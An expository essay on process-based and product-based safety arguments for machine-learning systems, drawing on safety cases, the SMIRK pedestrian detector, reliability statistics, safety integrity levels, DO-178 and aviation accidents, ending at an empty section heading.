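# Process-based safety arguments for machine-learning systems: what they can show, how they combine with measured evidence, and how they fit agile development

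## What is a process-based safety argument?

In a process-based safety argument, a system's makers argue that it is safe enough to use because they developed it in the right way. For example, they may have employed competent engineers, followed a recognised standard and had independent reviewers check the work. Makers of railway signalling, aircraft software, cars and medical devices have long relied on such arguments, especially for software, whose failure rate is hard to measure before release. A product-based argument relies instead on evidence about the finished system, such as test results, analysis or proof.

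Machine learning makes both kinds of argument harder. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and it often works among people and in conditions that nobody can fully specify. According to *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), safety engineers must still close gaps before they can show that such systems have the integrity expected of conventional safety-critical systems. This raises the question of what we can infer about a learned system, whose behaviour is uncertain, from how its developers built it.

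### The safety case

Such an argument usually appears in a safety case (also called an assurance case), which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 spurred the practice on. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed the theory in the 1990s, building on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need a safety case before approval. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to a recent debate about writing safety cases for frontier AI systems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins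 found very little research that tests whether safety cases make systems safer.

In a safety case, a claim is a statement that somebody wants others to accept, such as "the brake does not fire without cause". Evidence is the material that ultimately supports the claim, for example a test report or the record of a review. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument needs but does not support.

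One example is SMIRK, a camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it and published the complete safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn that it should never be used in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network classifies it in the camera image, and the car brakes at full power if the network detects a pedestrian. Another check rejects images that do not resemble the training data. The operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, is deliberately limited to a small set of scenes on rural roads.

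The team's hazard analysis identified two dangers. The system could miss a pedestrian, which can kill, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for a "ghost", such as an animal or a traffic cone, which can also kill and leaves the driver almost no chance to react. The team then required the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to keep false alarms within 80 metres to at most 0.1% per image. Meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet, because a network tuned to miss fewer pedestrians usually raises more false alarms.

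Engineers often draw a safety case as a top-down diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets the rules. For the detector, a rectangle at the top would hold the main claim, called a goal: "The detector is acceptably safe for emergency braking on the stated roads." A context symbol beside it would define those roads. Below the goal, a parallelogram would give the strategy, "argue over each hazard in turn", and an oval marked A beside it would state the assumption that the team has found all credible hazards. Below these, one rectangle would cover missed pedestrians and another ghost braking, each leading down to a circle that refers to an item of evidence. An oval marked J would give a reason for choosing a claim or strategy, and a small hollow diamond under a rectangle would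 mark a claim that still lacks support.

The arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and a hollow one means "in the context of". At every junction the reader should ask whether the upper claim would follow if everything beneath it were true. The weak spot in the detector's diagram is the oval marked A, because if it is false, the top claim can fail even when both branches are flawless. SCSC is explicit that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and the diagram only shows a critic where to challenge it.

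### One argument from process, one from product

In ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a product argument makes a "direct appeal to features of the implemented item", while a process argument appeals to "features of the development and assessment process". *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) quotes both definitions and works out what each argument should contain for an automated vehicle. Its process argument addresses whether the organisation is capable of building a safe vehicle, so it covers safety culture, staff training, procedures after release, and the reasons for choosing one standard over another. Its product argument addresses whether the vehicle stays within agreed risk limits, both statistically across all its driving and in each scenario.

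For the pedestrian detector, a short argument from process might run like this:

> The team developed the detector to the applicable safety standards. Reviewers inspected its requirements and the specification of its training data, and the team corrected the errors they found. An independent auditor confirmed that the team carried out every required activity. Therefore the detector is acceptably safe on the stated roads.

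And one from product:

> The detector missed fewer than one in N pedestrians within 50 metres on test images not used in training, and N is large enough for this use. Therefore the detector is acceptably safe on the stated roads.

A critic of the first argument could ask whether the standards' methods suit a neural network, and whether the auditor checked how well the team did each activity or only that the team did it. A more serious objection is that a team could do everything on the list and still release a detector that misses people in wheelchairs. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes a "large inductive gap" between a well-run process and a required failure rate. In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion more or less probable, but never certain.

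The product argument looks stronger, but it also has weaknesses. Its strength depends on who chose the test images, whether they include dusk, rain and small children, and whether the team tried many versions of the network and reported the one that happened to score best. It also depends on how large N has to be. SMIRK's limit of 7% puts N at about 14, which is less alarming than it sounds because the limit applies to single images and the camera has to supply at least ten a second.

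The answers to most of these questions about the test are facts about process. Habli and colleagues raise similar questions about conventional software testing: whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether they generated and ran the test cases systematically, and whether each safety requirement can be traced to a test. They propose attaching a small process argument to every item of product evidence, so that readers of the safety case can see why they should trust each item where it is presented.

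Process and product are therefore better understood as two ends of a scale than as separate categories. A test result is evidence about the product, but a process produced it, and a careless process can make it worthless. *On Software Certification*, by Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, contrasts software with a baby walker, which is certified by running precisely defined tests on the walker itself and measuring the outcome. That approach is near the product end. An older practice in nuclear power is near the process end. According to *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper on off-the-shelf digital devices, nuclear assessors traditionally took compliance with accepted practice to imply adequate safety.

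Much real evidence falls between evidence about the process and evidence about the product. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, one of SMIRK's requirements and one of its data specification. Each reviewer read the document alone, and two weeks after the reading began they met to pool their findings. The authors then revised the text, and the reviewers who had raised an issue checked the correction. The team also compared the reviewers' separate findings to get a rough numerical estimate of how much work remained, reasoning that reviewers who independently find the same faults have probably missed few others. The inspections are process evidence, but they bear directly on two documents that shape the product.

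### Faults and uncertainty

The development process matters even when the product can be tested, partly because of how software fails. A random fault comes from physical wear, as when a solder joint cracks or a sensor corrodes. Engineers can't predict which unit will fail next, but the failure rate across thousands of units is fairly stable, so they can estimate it from experience. A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification or design. Every copy has it, and it causes a failure whenever the right circumstances occur. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Rushby writes in *Scientific Certification* that "software is nothing but design". Since these mistakes are made during development, it is sensible to look for them there.

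A blind spot in a trained network is a systematic fault, like a software bug, because once training stops the network always gives the same answer for the same image. Its effects look random because chance determines who steps into the road and what they are wearing. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians per image and each miss is independent, the chance of missing the same person in five successive images is 0.07⁵, less than two in a million. But successive images show the person in nearly the same way against nearly the same background, so a network that fails on the first may well fail on all five. SMIRK therefore has a separate requirement that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the network must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

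A parallel distinction separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Even someone who knew the detector's true miss rate could not say whether it would miss the next pedestrian. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, for example of the true miss rate on wet roads at dusk. Further testing reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

Habli and colleagues use the distinction between chance and ignorance to explain what a process argument does. A required failure rate concerns chance, while compliance with a standard gives confidence in the work and so addresses ignorance. Anyone who offers compliance in place of a failure rate has to explain why the remaining ignorance is small enough for the rate the system needs. That explanation may be harder to avoid for learned systems. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes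 that assuring them, unlike assuring traditional software, will require statistical arguments about the failures that remain.

### Verification, validation and the V-model

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification, and the system built to it, do what people need in the real world. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, describes an accident that shows how this can happen.

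On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in heavy rain ran into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The software had done exactly what its specification required. The spoilers and thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, must never deploy in flight. That high-level requirement was sound, and the designers had turned it into detailed conditions. In simplified form, the spoilers needed either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, and the reversers needed the weight. The crew had banked the aircraft for a crosswind and met a tailwind, so it touched down on one side only, and water on the runway kept the wheel from spinning up. Neither condition was met, and the pilots had no override.

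The V-model arranges development around both checks. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from hazards and system requirements to component requirements and then detailed design. At the bottom, they write the code or train the network. They then work up the right arm, testing the parts, the assembled parts, and finally the complete system in its intended setting. Each level of testing checks the work against the specification at the same level on the left arm.

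SMIRK's left arm starts with one system requirement, which is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It then moves to limits on misses and false alarms, and finally to requirements for the training data. In the right arm, the team tested the network on images kept out of training, then tested the whole system in the simulator.

### The "4+1" principles

Software standards for aircraft, cars and general industrial control use different terms and recommend different methods, but Hawkins and colleagues found that they share the same principles. These are called the "4+1" principles because four are about the software and one, about confidence, applies across the other four. The table pairs each principle with one typical development measure and applies it to the pedestrian detector.

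| Principle | Typical measure | For the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety requirements address the software's contribution to system hazards | Hazard analysis, for instance with fault trees | Limits on missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Detailed requirements keep the intent of the original ones | Tracing each requirement to its source, with reasons | Why is a four-second warning enough to stop the car? |
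| 3. The software satisfies its safety requirements | Testing against each requirement | Miss rate on images kept out of training |
| 4. Developers find and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | Failure analysis of the design | What does the brake do if the camera image freezes? |
| 4+1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | Stricter independent review where more is at stake | Closest scrutiny for the part that can trigger the brake |

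The fourth principle is the least obvious, since it concerns behaviour that no requirement mentions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its crew false warnings and issued dangerous autopilot commands. One accelerometer had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly stopped using it. But a restart erased the record of the fault, and when the backup sensor also failed, the software started using the broken one again. The last principle is why standards grade their requirements, for instance by safety integrity level. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, a separate hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so the software needs less assurance than it would without that backup.

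Each principle is a condition that the software or its safety case must meet, and a team can carry out the corresponding measure without meeting that condition. Hawkins and colleagues see this risk especially in the second row. They note that the standards all require traceability but put little weight on recording why a detailed requirement preserves the intent of the one above it. At Warsaw, a documented link from the 12-ton threshold to "only on the ground" would have looked correct without showing that the threshold preserved that intent.

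## Why do safety standards rely on process, and is there evidence that it works?

Standards rely on process mainly because nobody can test software for long enough to show that it fails as rarely as safety demands. The arithmetic takes a few lines. Suppose that a system fails at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). If t is long enough to push that chance down to α, a system that bad would very probably have failed during the test. A tester who saw no failures can then say, with confidence 1 − α, that the true rate is below λ. Solving for t gives:

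t ≥ ln(1/α) / λ

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3. So it takes 3,000 hours without a failure, about four months, to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours. For 99% confidence the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3.

Civil aviation's best-known requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Running a system for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure would give only 63% confidence that it meets the requirement. Reaching 95% would take about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and other writers often quote their figure of 114,155 years. That is how long ten copies running in parallel would take, on average, to produce one failure if each had a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on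 a ten-hour flight. One copy would take more than a million years, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

The target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is less extreme than it looks. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also carries many systems that could cause such a failure.

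One way engineers have tried to avoid the wait is to track how reliability improves as testers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a small experimental program, whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after one bug fix to 0.08% after six. On the fitted trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Real debugging shows the same diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that had to run almost 12 times as long to raise its mean time to failure by a factor of 3.6. Testers soon find the faults that cause frequent failures, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

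Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly.

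Littlewood and Strigini also describe the problem in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after a test of 1,000 must more or less have expected them before the test. Only some other kind of evidence could justify such a strong prior belief, and the obvious candidate is how the team built the program.

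Habli and colleagues say that testing before release can usually demonstrate failure rates no lower than 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. Demonstrating these rates at 95% confidence takes between four months and three and a half years of failure-free running. This is a practical limit and can move. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and denied that they had ever set a fixed number. They wrote that faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the method for deciding which outputs are correct can be trusted.

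The formula also overstates what testing shows, because it assumes a constant failure rate. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, then fails on 29 February 2020. Under the formula, those hours would have justified 95% confidence in fewer than one failure per 11,700 hours. The count of failure-free hours also restarts whenever the software changes, unless the team can show that the earlier evidence is still valid.

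### From a target rate to a list of methods

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, and covers most industries apart from aviation and medical devices. It grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure rates. It uses one scale for functions that act only when something goes wrong and another for functions that act all the time. Cars have their own standard, but the pedestrian detector illustrates both scales. Missing a pedestrian is a failure on demand, since the brake has to act only when a collision is close. Ghost braking can happen at any moment of a drive, so a rate per hour suits it better.

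The table gives both scales. It also gives the failure-free history that an annex to IEC 61508 specifies, at 95% confidence, for justifying existing software by its record. Daniels and Tudor reproduce these figures.

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |
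| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |

The annex's figures match the strict end of each band. Showing only that a system falls somewhere inside its band would take a tenth as long, but even the lowest level on the hourly scale would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years, which is longer than most testing before release. The on-demand scale is easier to test against, because testers can often run thousands of demands one after another. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because of this limit, standards are unlikely to require a number, and a team that only follows the standard may miss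 a chance to reduce risk.

Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown that fails no more than once in 5,000 demands. That is a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the function is SIL 3. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the hardware but not for new software, so for the software they look up the techniques that the standard's tables recommend, or highly recommend, for SIL 3. These include module testing, coding rules and static analysis, which is automated inspection of the code without running it. The team applies the techniques, an assessor checks that it did, and people start to call the result "SIL 3 software", although nobody has measured its failure rate.

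*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) explains that Britain's Health and Safety Executive introduced integrity levels as an alternative to probabilities, because people thought that systematic faults couldn't be treated probabilistically. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels, so each level came to specify both how often a function may fail and the recommended methods for developing its software. Bishop sees "no technical basis" for the link between the two, and calls it an abuse of the standard to claim that software achieves the failure rate because its developers used those methods.

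Aviation's software standard, DO-178, does not claim that following its process achieves a particular failure rate. It assigns software a level according to how bad the consequences of a failure would be, with Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Higher levels have more objectives, and more of them need independent checking. But developing software to a level, according to DO-178B, "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The current version, DO-178C, keeps this warning, and aviation's requirement of 10⁻⁹ per flying hour excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this approach. In their paraphrase, regulators require a very low failure probability, cannot prove that anyone has achieved it, and so settle for some other method that is not good enough. They later acknowledged that some readers thought this a caricature. The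 standard's disclaimer is at least candid, although engineers still associate Level A with 10⁻⁹ per flying hour.

### Does a stricter process produce fewer failures?

The best evidence would come from comparing how often programs of similar size and purpose, written to different levels, fail in service. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, gives three reasons why this is so difficult: investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the target failure rates are so low that a good program and a mediocre one may both run for years without a dangerous failure.

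McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he accepted that his assessment was not conclusive. Felix Redmill had made a related point about IEC 61508 in 2000, describing its choice of methods for each SIL as the result of "value judgements" (quoted by Habli and colleagues). Neither man showed that strict processes fail to help, and a committee's judgement about which methods to require can be sound even without failure data to support it.

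Bishop offers something more concrete, from a project that followed a SIL 1 process. The team wrote 200,000 lines of new code and found about 800 faults in it, of which 25 were dangerous. From the trend in fault discovery, he and his colleagues estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when the final tests began. They then used a theorem to turn faults into a failure rate. If a program enters a test with N faults, and testers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, the failure rate after T hours is at most:

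N / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718

A fault that often causes failures will almost certainly have shown up within T hours, and one that very rarely causes them adds little to the failure rate. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in T hours, and its expected contribution to the failure rate is 1/(eT).

After 1,060 hours of testing, the bound was one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures on average. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which by the zero-failure formula gives 63% confidence that the mean time between such failures is at least 3,000 hours. Although the team had followed the SIL 1 process, the evidence fell short of the SIL 1 rate by a factor of more than 30. The true rate may be better, because the bound is a worst case and 3,000 hours is a short record.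 The shortfall did not make the system unsafe, because other safeguards stood between a software failure and an accident.

The data come from one anonymous project, though Bishop calls them fairly typical of SIL 1 work. His point about program size is more damaging. The number of faults grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines, so the same process would leave about a twentieth as many faults in a 10,000-line program. He estimates that this program would meet the SIL 1 target after 10,000 hours of testing. If the same methods can meet or miss the target depending on program length, they cannot determine the failure rate on their own. Any comparison between levels also has to allow for size, since engineers may well keep their most critical programs short.

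Published defect densities, the number of faults found per thousand lines of delivered code, seem to be better evidence. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) collects some of the best figures. Ladkin and three other specialists agreed that good practice at the time produced code with fewer than one defect per thousand lines. The programmer Les Hatton had reached 0.24 under his own strict rules for the C language. Praxis, a British company that used mathematical proof, reported 0.22 for a system that advises helicopter pilots landing on ships and 0.04 for the Mondex smart card.

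These results suggest that careful methods help, but the Praxis figures come from the company itself and rest on about six defects in one program and four in the other. Hatton counted only executable lines, whereas Praxis also counted comments and annotations, which lowers its defect density. Defect counts also depend on use, since users find more faults in a program that they use heavily. Most importantly, defect density doesn't measure how often a program fails, because a single fault in code that runs on every landing can cause more failures than ten in code that almost never runs.

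There is also very little published data on the density of faults in delivered software, as Thomas (2021) regretted in a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. In another message to the list, *Request for links to papers about software defect densities*, he asked for something more recent than the work he knew, which was over 30 years old.

Data from aircraft in service are more encouraging. *Avionics software problem occurrence rates* (Shooman, 1996), cited by Habli and colleagues, gives operational records that suggest fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a thousand times better than testing before release can usually show. These records include only problems that someone noticed, traced to software and reported, so they can understate the failure rate. They also come too late to help a regulator decide whether a new aircraft may fly.

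Daniels and Tudor give the longest record, covering nearly 30 years of DO-178B and its successor. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote. They report that no airliner in that period was destroyed in passenger service because software written to the standard failed to implement its requirements. This record is much better than testing could have demonstrated in advance, as a rough calculation shows. If each of those jets flew 3,000 hours a year and its critical software failed at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the fleet would suffer about 8,000 critical failures a year. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the same gap between what tests can demonstrate and what avionics need.

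As worded, however, that record leaves out accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified and the requirements were wrong, as at Warsaw. At São Paulo in 2007, another A320 ran off the runway after the pilot had moved only one of the two thrust levers to reverse. A requirement prevented either thrust reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or reverse. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a sensor failed and the software pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor count these cases themselves and call requirements the weak link. The record is therefore good evidence that aviation's process makes code match its specification, but it does little to show that the process makes the specification safe.

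Accident counts also leave out near misses. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines through lack of fuel and diverted to Amsterdam. Rushby explains that the aircraft had two fuel-control computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one would control the fuel. The one they selected could not send data, and further backups stayed idle because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

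There is also no comparison group, because no airline carries passengers on jets with uncertified flight software. Nobody can say how much of the safety record is due to DO-178 and how much to trained pilots, backup systems, cautious design or a culture in which engineers report their mistakes. Rushby suspects this culture contributes a good deal to safety and worries that outsourcing is weakening it. If he is right, another industry could adopt the standard without becoming as safe.

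More recent evidence has not settled the matter. Daniels and Tudor describe a blind trial that a Warwick University group ran in 2018. The organisers planted 48 errors in real requirements and designs for six automotive functions. One person looked for them by hand, another used a commercial checking tool, and a third used Modelworks, a tool based on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what software does). All three found all 48 errors. Modelworks also found one that nobody had planted, and cut the time by 60 to 80%. Tudor's company makes Modelworks, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Even taken at face value, the trial shows that the more rigorous method was faster but gives little evidence that it was more thorough.

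In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), a discussion among safety engineers, Derek Jones described it as a belief of the field that following a process leads to reliable code. A reply pointed to one small program with a good result, an access-control system called Tokeneer with about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers tried to make it free of bugs, and people later found two.

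Specialists have complained about this gap for decades. In *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, Littlewood (1996) wrote that recommendations about good practice rested at best on anecdote. Fifteen years later, he and Strigini still found little hard evidence, and were astonished that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what following the methods for a given SIL shows about a system. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. These complaints come largely from a small circle of British and German researchers who cite one another, so they should not count as many separate findings. They establish that the evidence is missing, but they don't show that process fails to work.

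### What compliance is worth

Standards preserve lessons from past accidents, which is a good argument for them that doesn't depend on failure rates. One company may never see the accident that taught the rest of its industry to check for a particular mistake, but a standard can still tell it to check. Rushby, a critic, concedes that this works well in fields that are stable or change slowly, and gives the successive revisions of DO-178 as an example. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that asking for stricter practice where more is at stake is a reasonable way to achieve good results, but they object to treating it as proof that a team has achieved them.

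Some methods also have a demonstrable effect. A team that writes in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language with its own checking tool, can prove that its program will never crash from errors such as dividing by zero. Ladkin notes that such rigorous methods eliminate whole classes of error. This is the strongest part of the defence, but the proof is about the finished program and would be just as convincing if no standard had required it.

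Rushby's main criticism is that standards specify the evidence a team must produce but leave out the argument. He finds "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals". For example, DO-178 requires a test-coverage measure called MC/DC at its highest level. For every decision in the code, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The pedestrian detector's car brakes if three conditions hold: an object is less than four seconds away, the network sees a pedestrian, and the image resembles the training data. Four tests cover that decision. In one, all three conditions hold and the car brakes. In each of the others, a different condition fails and the car does not brake. Passing these tests shows that the code combines the conditions correctly, but not whether four seconds is enough. Rushby asks whether such coverage is supposed to be evidence of good testing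 or of good requirements. DO-178 doesn't specify, so an assessor can confirm that the team did the tests without knowing what they were meant to establish.

He is just as doubtful about requiring more kinds of evidence at higher levels. This makes sense only if different methods tend to miss different faults, and the experiment with 27 versions of one program suggests that we shouldn't assume they do.

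Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, shows how little the name of a method can guarantee. IEC 61508 highly recommends "formal methods" for the most critical software. Suppose a company has a summer intern use a respected tool to prove that its design satisfies its requirements. The company has, in a sense, used formal methods, but the intern may have misread the requirements, or the company may have built a different design from the one she checked. Ladkin lists 26 distinct tasks that the phrase "formal methods" could cover.

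Jackson (2013), in *5 criteria for credibility*, describes process arguments as arguments by "delegation", which are acceptable for consumers but not for producers. Car buyers have to rely on a certificate because they cannot inspect the car's software. A manufacturer whose safety case shows only that it followed the standard is relying on the judgment of a committee that never saw the car, even though it could inspect the software itself. The distinction is useful but slightly too simple, because manufacturers are also consumers. A carmaker that buys a compiler or a radar unit often has to trust its supplier's process, at least in part.

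For conventional software, then, compliance justifies some confidence, and more of it when a team is building something close to what it has built before. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much a perfect record could add. If a method has met its target on all of n past projects, and we began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed on the next one is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

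Ten successes out of ten give the next project a 92% chance of meeting its target, which still leaves one chance in twelve of missing it. Even this estimate is generous, because finding out whether a past project met a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes an enormous number of hours in service. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, which nobody has a way to measure. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The answer isn't obvious, even though both are flight software from the same industry. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) warns that growing interaction and integration between systems poses new problems even for aviation.

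The critics are right that engineers can't infer a failure rate from a list of methods, and some regulators have been similarly cautious. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had worked. The computerised protection system at Sizewell B originally had to fail less often than that. When people doubted that anyone could demonstrate such a low rate, analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable.

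## What do an unpredictable environment and unpredictable interactions do to a process argument?

A good process gives modest confidence in conventional software, and even that depends on three assumptions: engineers can write a complete specification before they build the system, every dangerous failure results from a human mistake, and a repeated test gives the same result. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, list similar assumptions and add that a human operator can take over when the machine fails. They conclude that engineers can't readily apply established standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C to AI systems, because these assumptions no longer hold.

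### What the specification leaves out

The pedestrian detector's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team must therefore define a pedestrian, which means deciding whether the word covers someone pushing a bicycle, a teenager on a skateboard, or a worker half inside a manhole. People settle such cases using knowledge that nobody writes down. The semantic gap is the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour they manage to specify. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace it to three causes: an environment too complex to predict, a system whose own behaviour and interactions are hard to predict, and the transfer of decisions to a machine that lacks a person's grasp of context.

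On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car under automated control killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Every driver knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks, but according to Fortune (2019), the investigators found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path.

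With a neural network, the gap is also harder to inspect, because training images replace much of the detailed specification. An image is a grid of pixel values, and no single pixel corresponds to "pedestrian". A reviewer can confirm that the data specification asks for wheelchair users and that the images include some, but not that the network has learned from them what the team meant. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where safety specialists called for new methods to close this gap between written requirements and data.

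Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that specifications of ordinary software also miss much of what people want from it, because that knowledge is tacit. She describes a chemical company that moved its plant operators into a central control room and found that it had less control than it expected. The operators had been anticipating problems from smells and changes in sound as they walked around the plant, and no instrument in the control room showed those.

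A complete specification was always an ideal, but projects differ in how far they fall short of it and whether they can fix the gaps. The designers of the Airbus that crashed at Warsaw had a short list of physical conditions for distinguishing flying from rolling on a runway, and after the accident they could see what was wrong with it. Rueß and Burton point out that people turn to AI mainly where nobody can fully know the operating conditions in advance. For example, a team that could specify a pedestrian completely would have little need to train a network to recognise one.

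### Harm when nothing is broken

A functional insufficiency is a limitation in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A triggering condition is an operating circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Both terms come from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers such harm.

For example, *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, which drove three 2023 car models towards an adult-sized dummy at 25 mph in the dark. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' outfits, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all, with or without lighting at the crossing. Both cars slowed for the dummy in some other clothes, so their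 sensors and brakes were working. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every run but one. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's regular night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers.

In this case the insufficiency is whatever prevented the two systems from recognising the dummy, and the strips are the triggering condition. IIHS could not tell why the systems failed. That matters for a process argument because a conventional process consists mostly of looking for mistakes. Reviewers compare each document with the one before it, and when a test fails, engineers trace the failure to a wrong line of code or a wrong requirement and correct it. But a network may fail on reflective strips without any such mistake, even if the engineers followed every instruction.

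Troubitsyna and colleagues say that learned models lack a fault model, meaning a tested theory of how a kind of component goes wrong. Engineers know what to control and test in hardware because it obeys physical laws, and in conventional software because it obeys logical ones. Nobody yet has a theory of learned models good enough to guide engineers in the same way. The seminar's participants concluded that a defensible process for building these models needs a validated theory of what to control and why. This objection is more serious than any single blind spot, because a standard's list of activities is only worth following if somebody has reason to think that those activities prevent failures.

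### Tests that do not repeat

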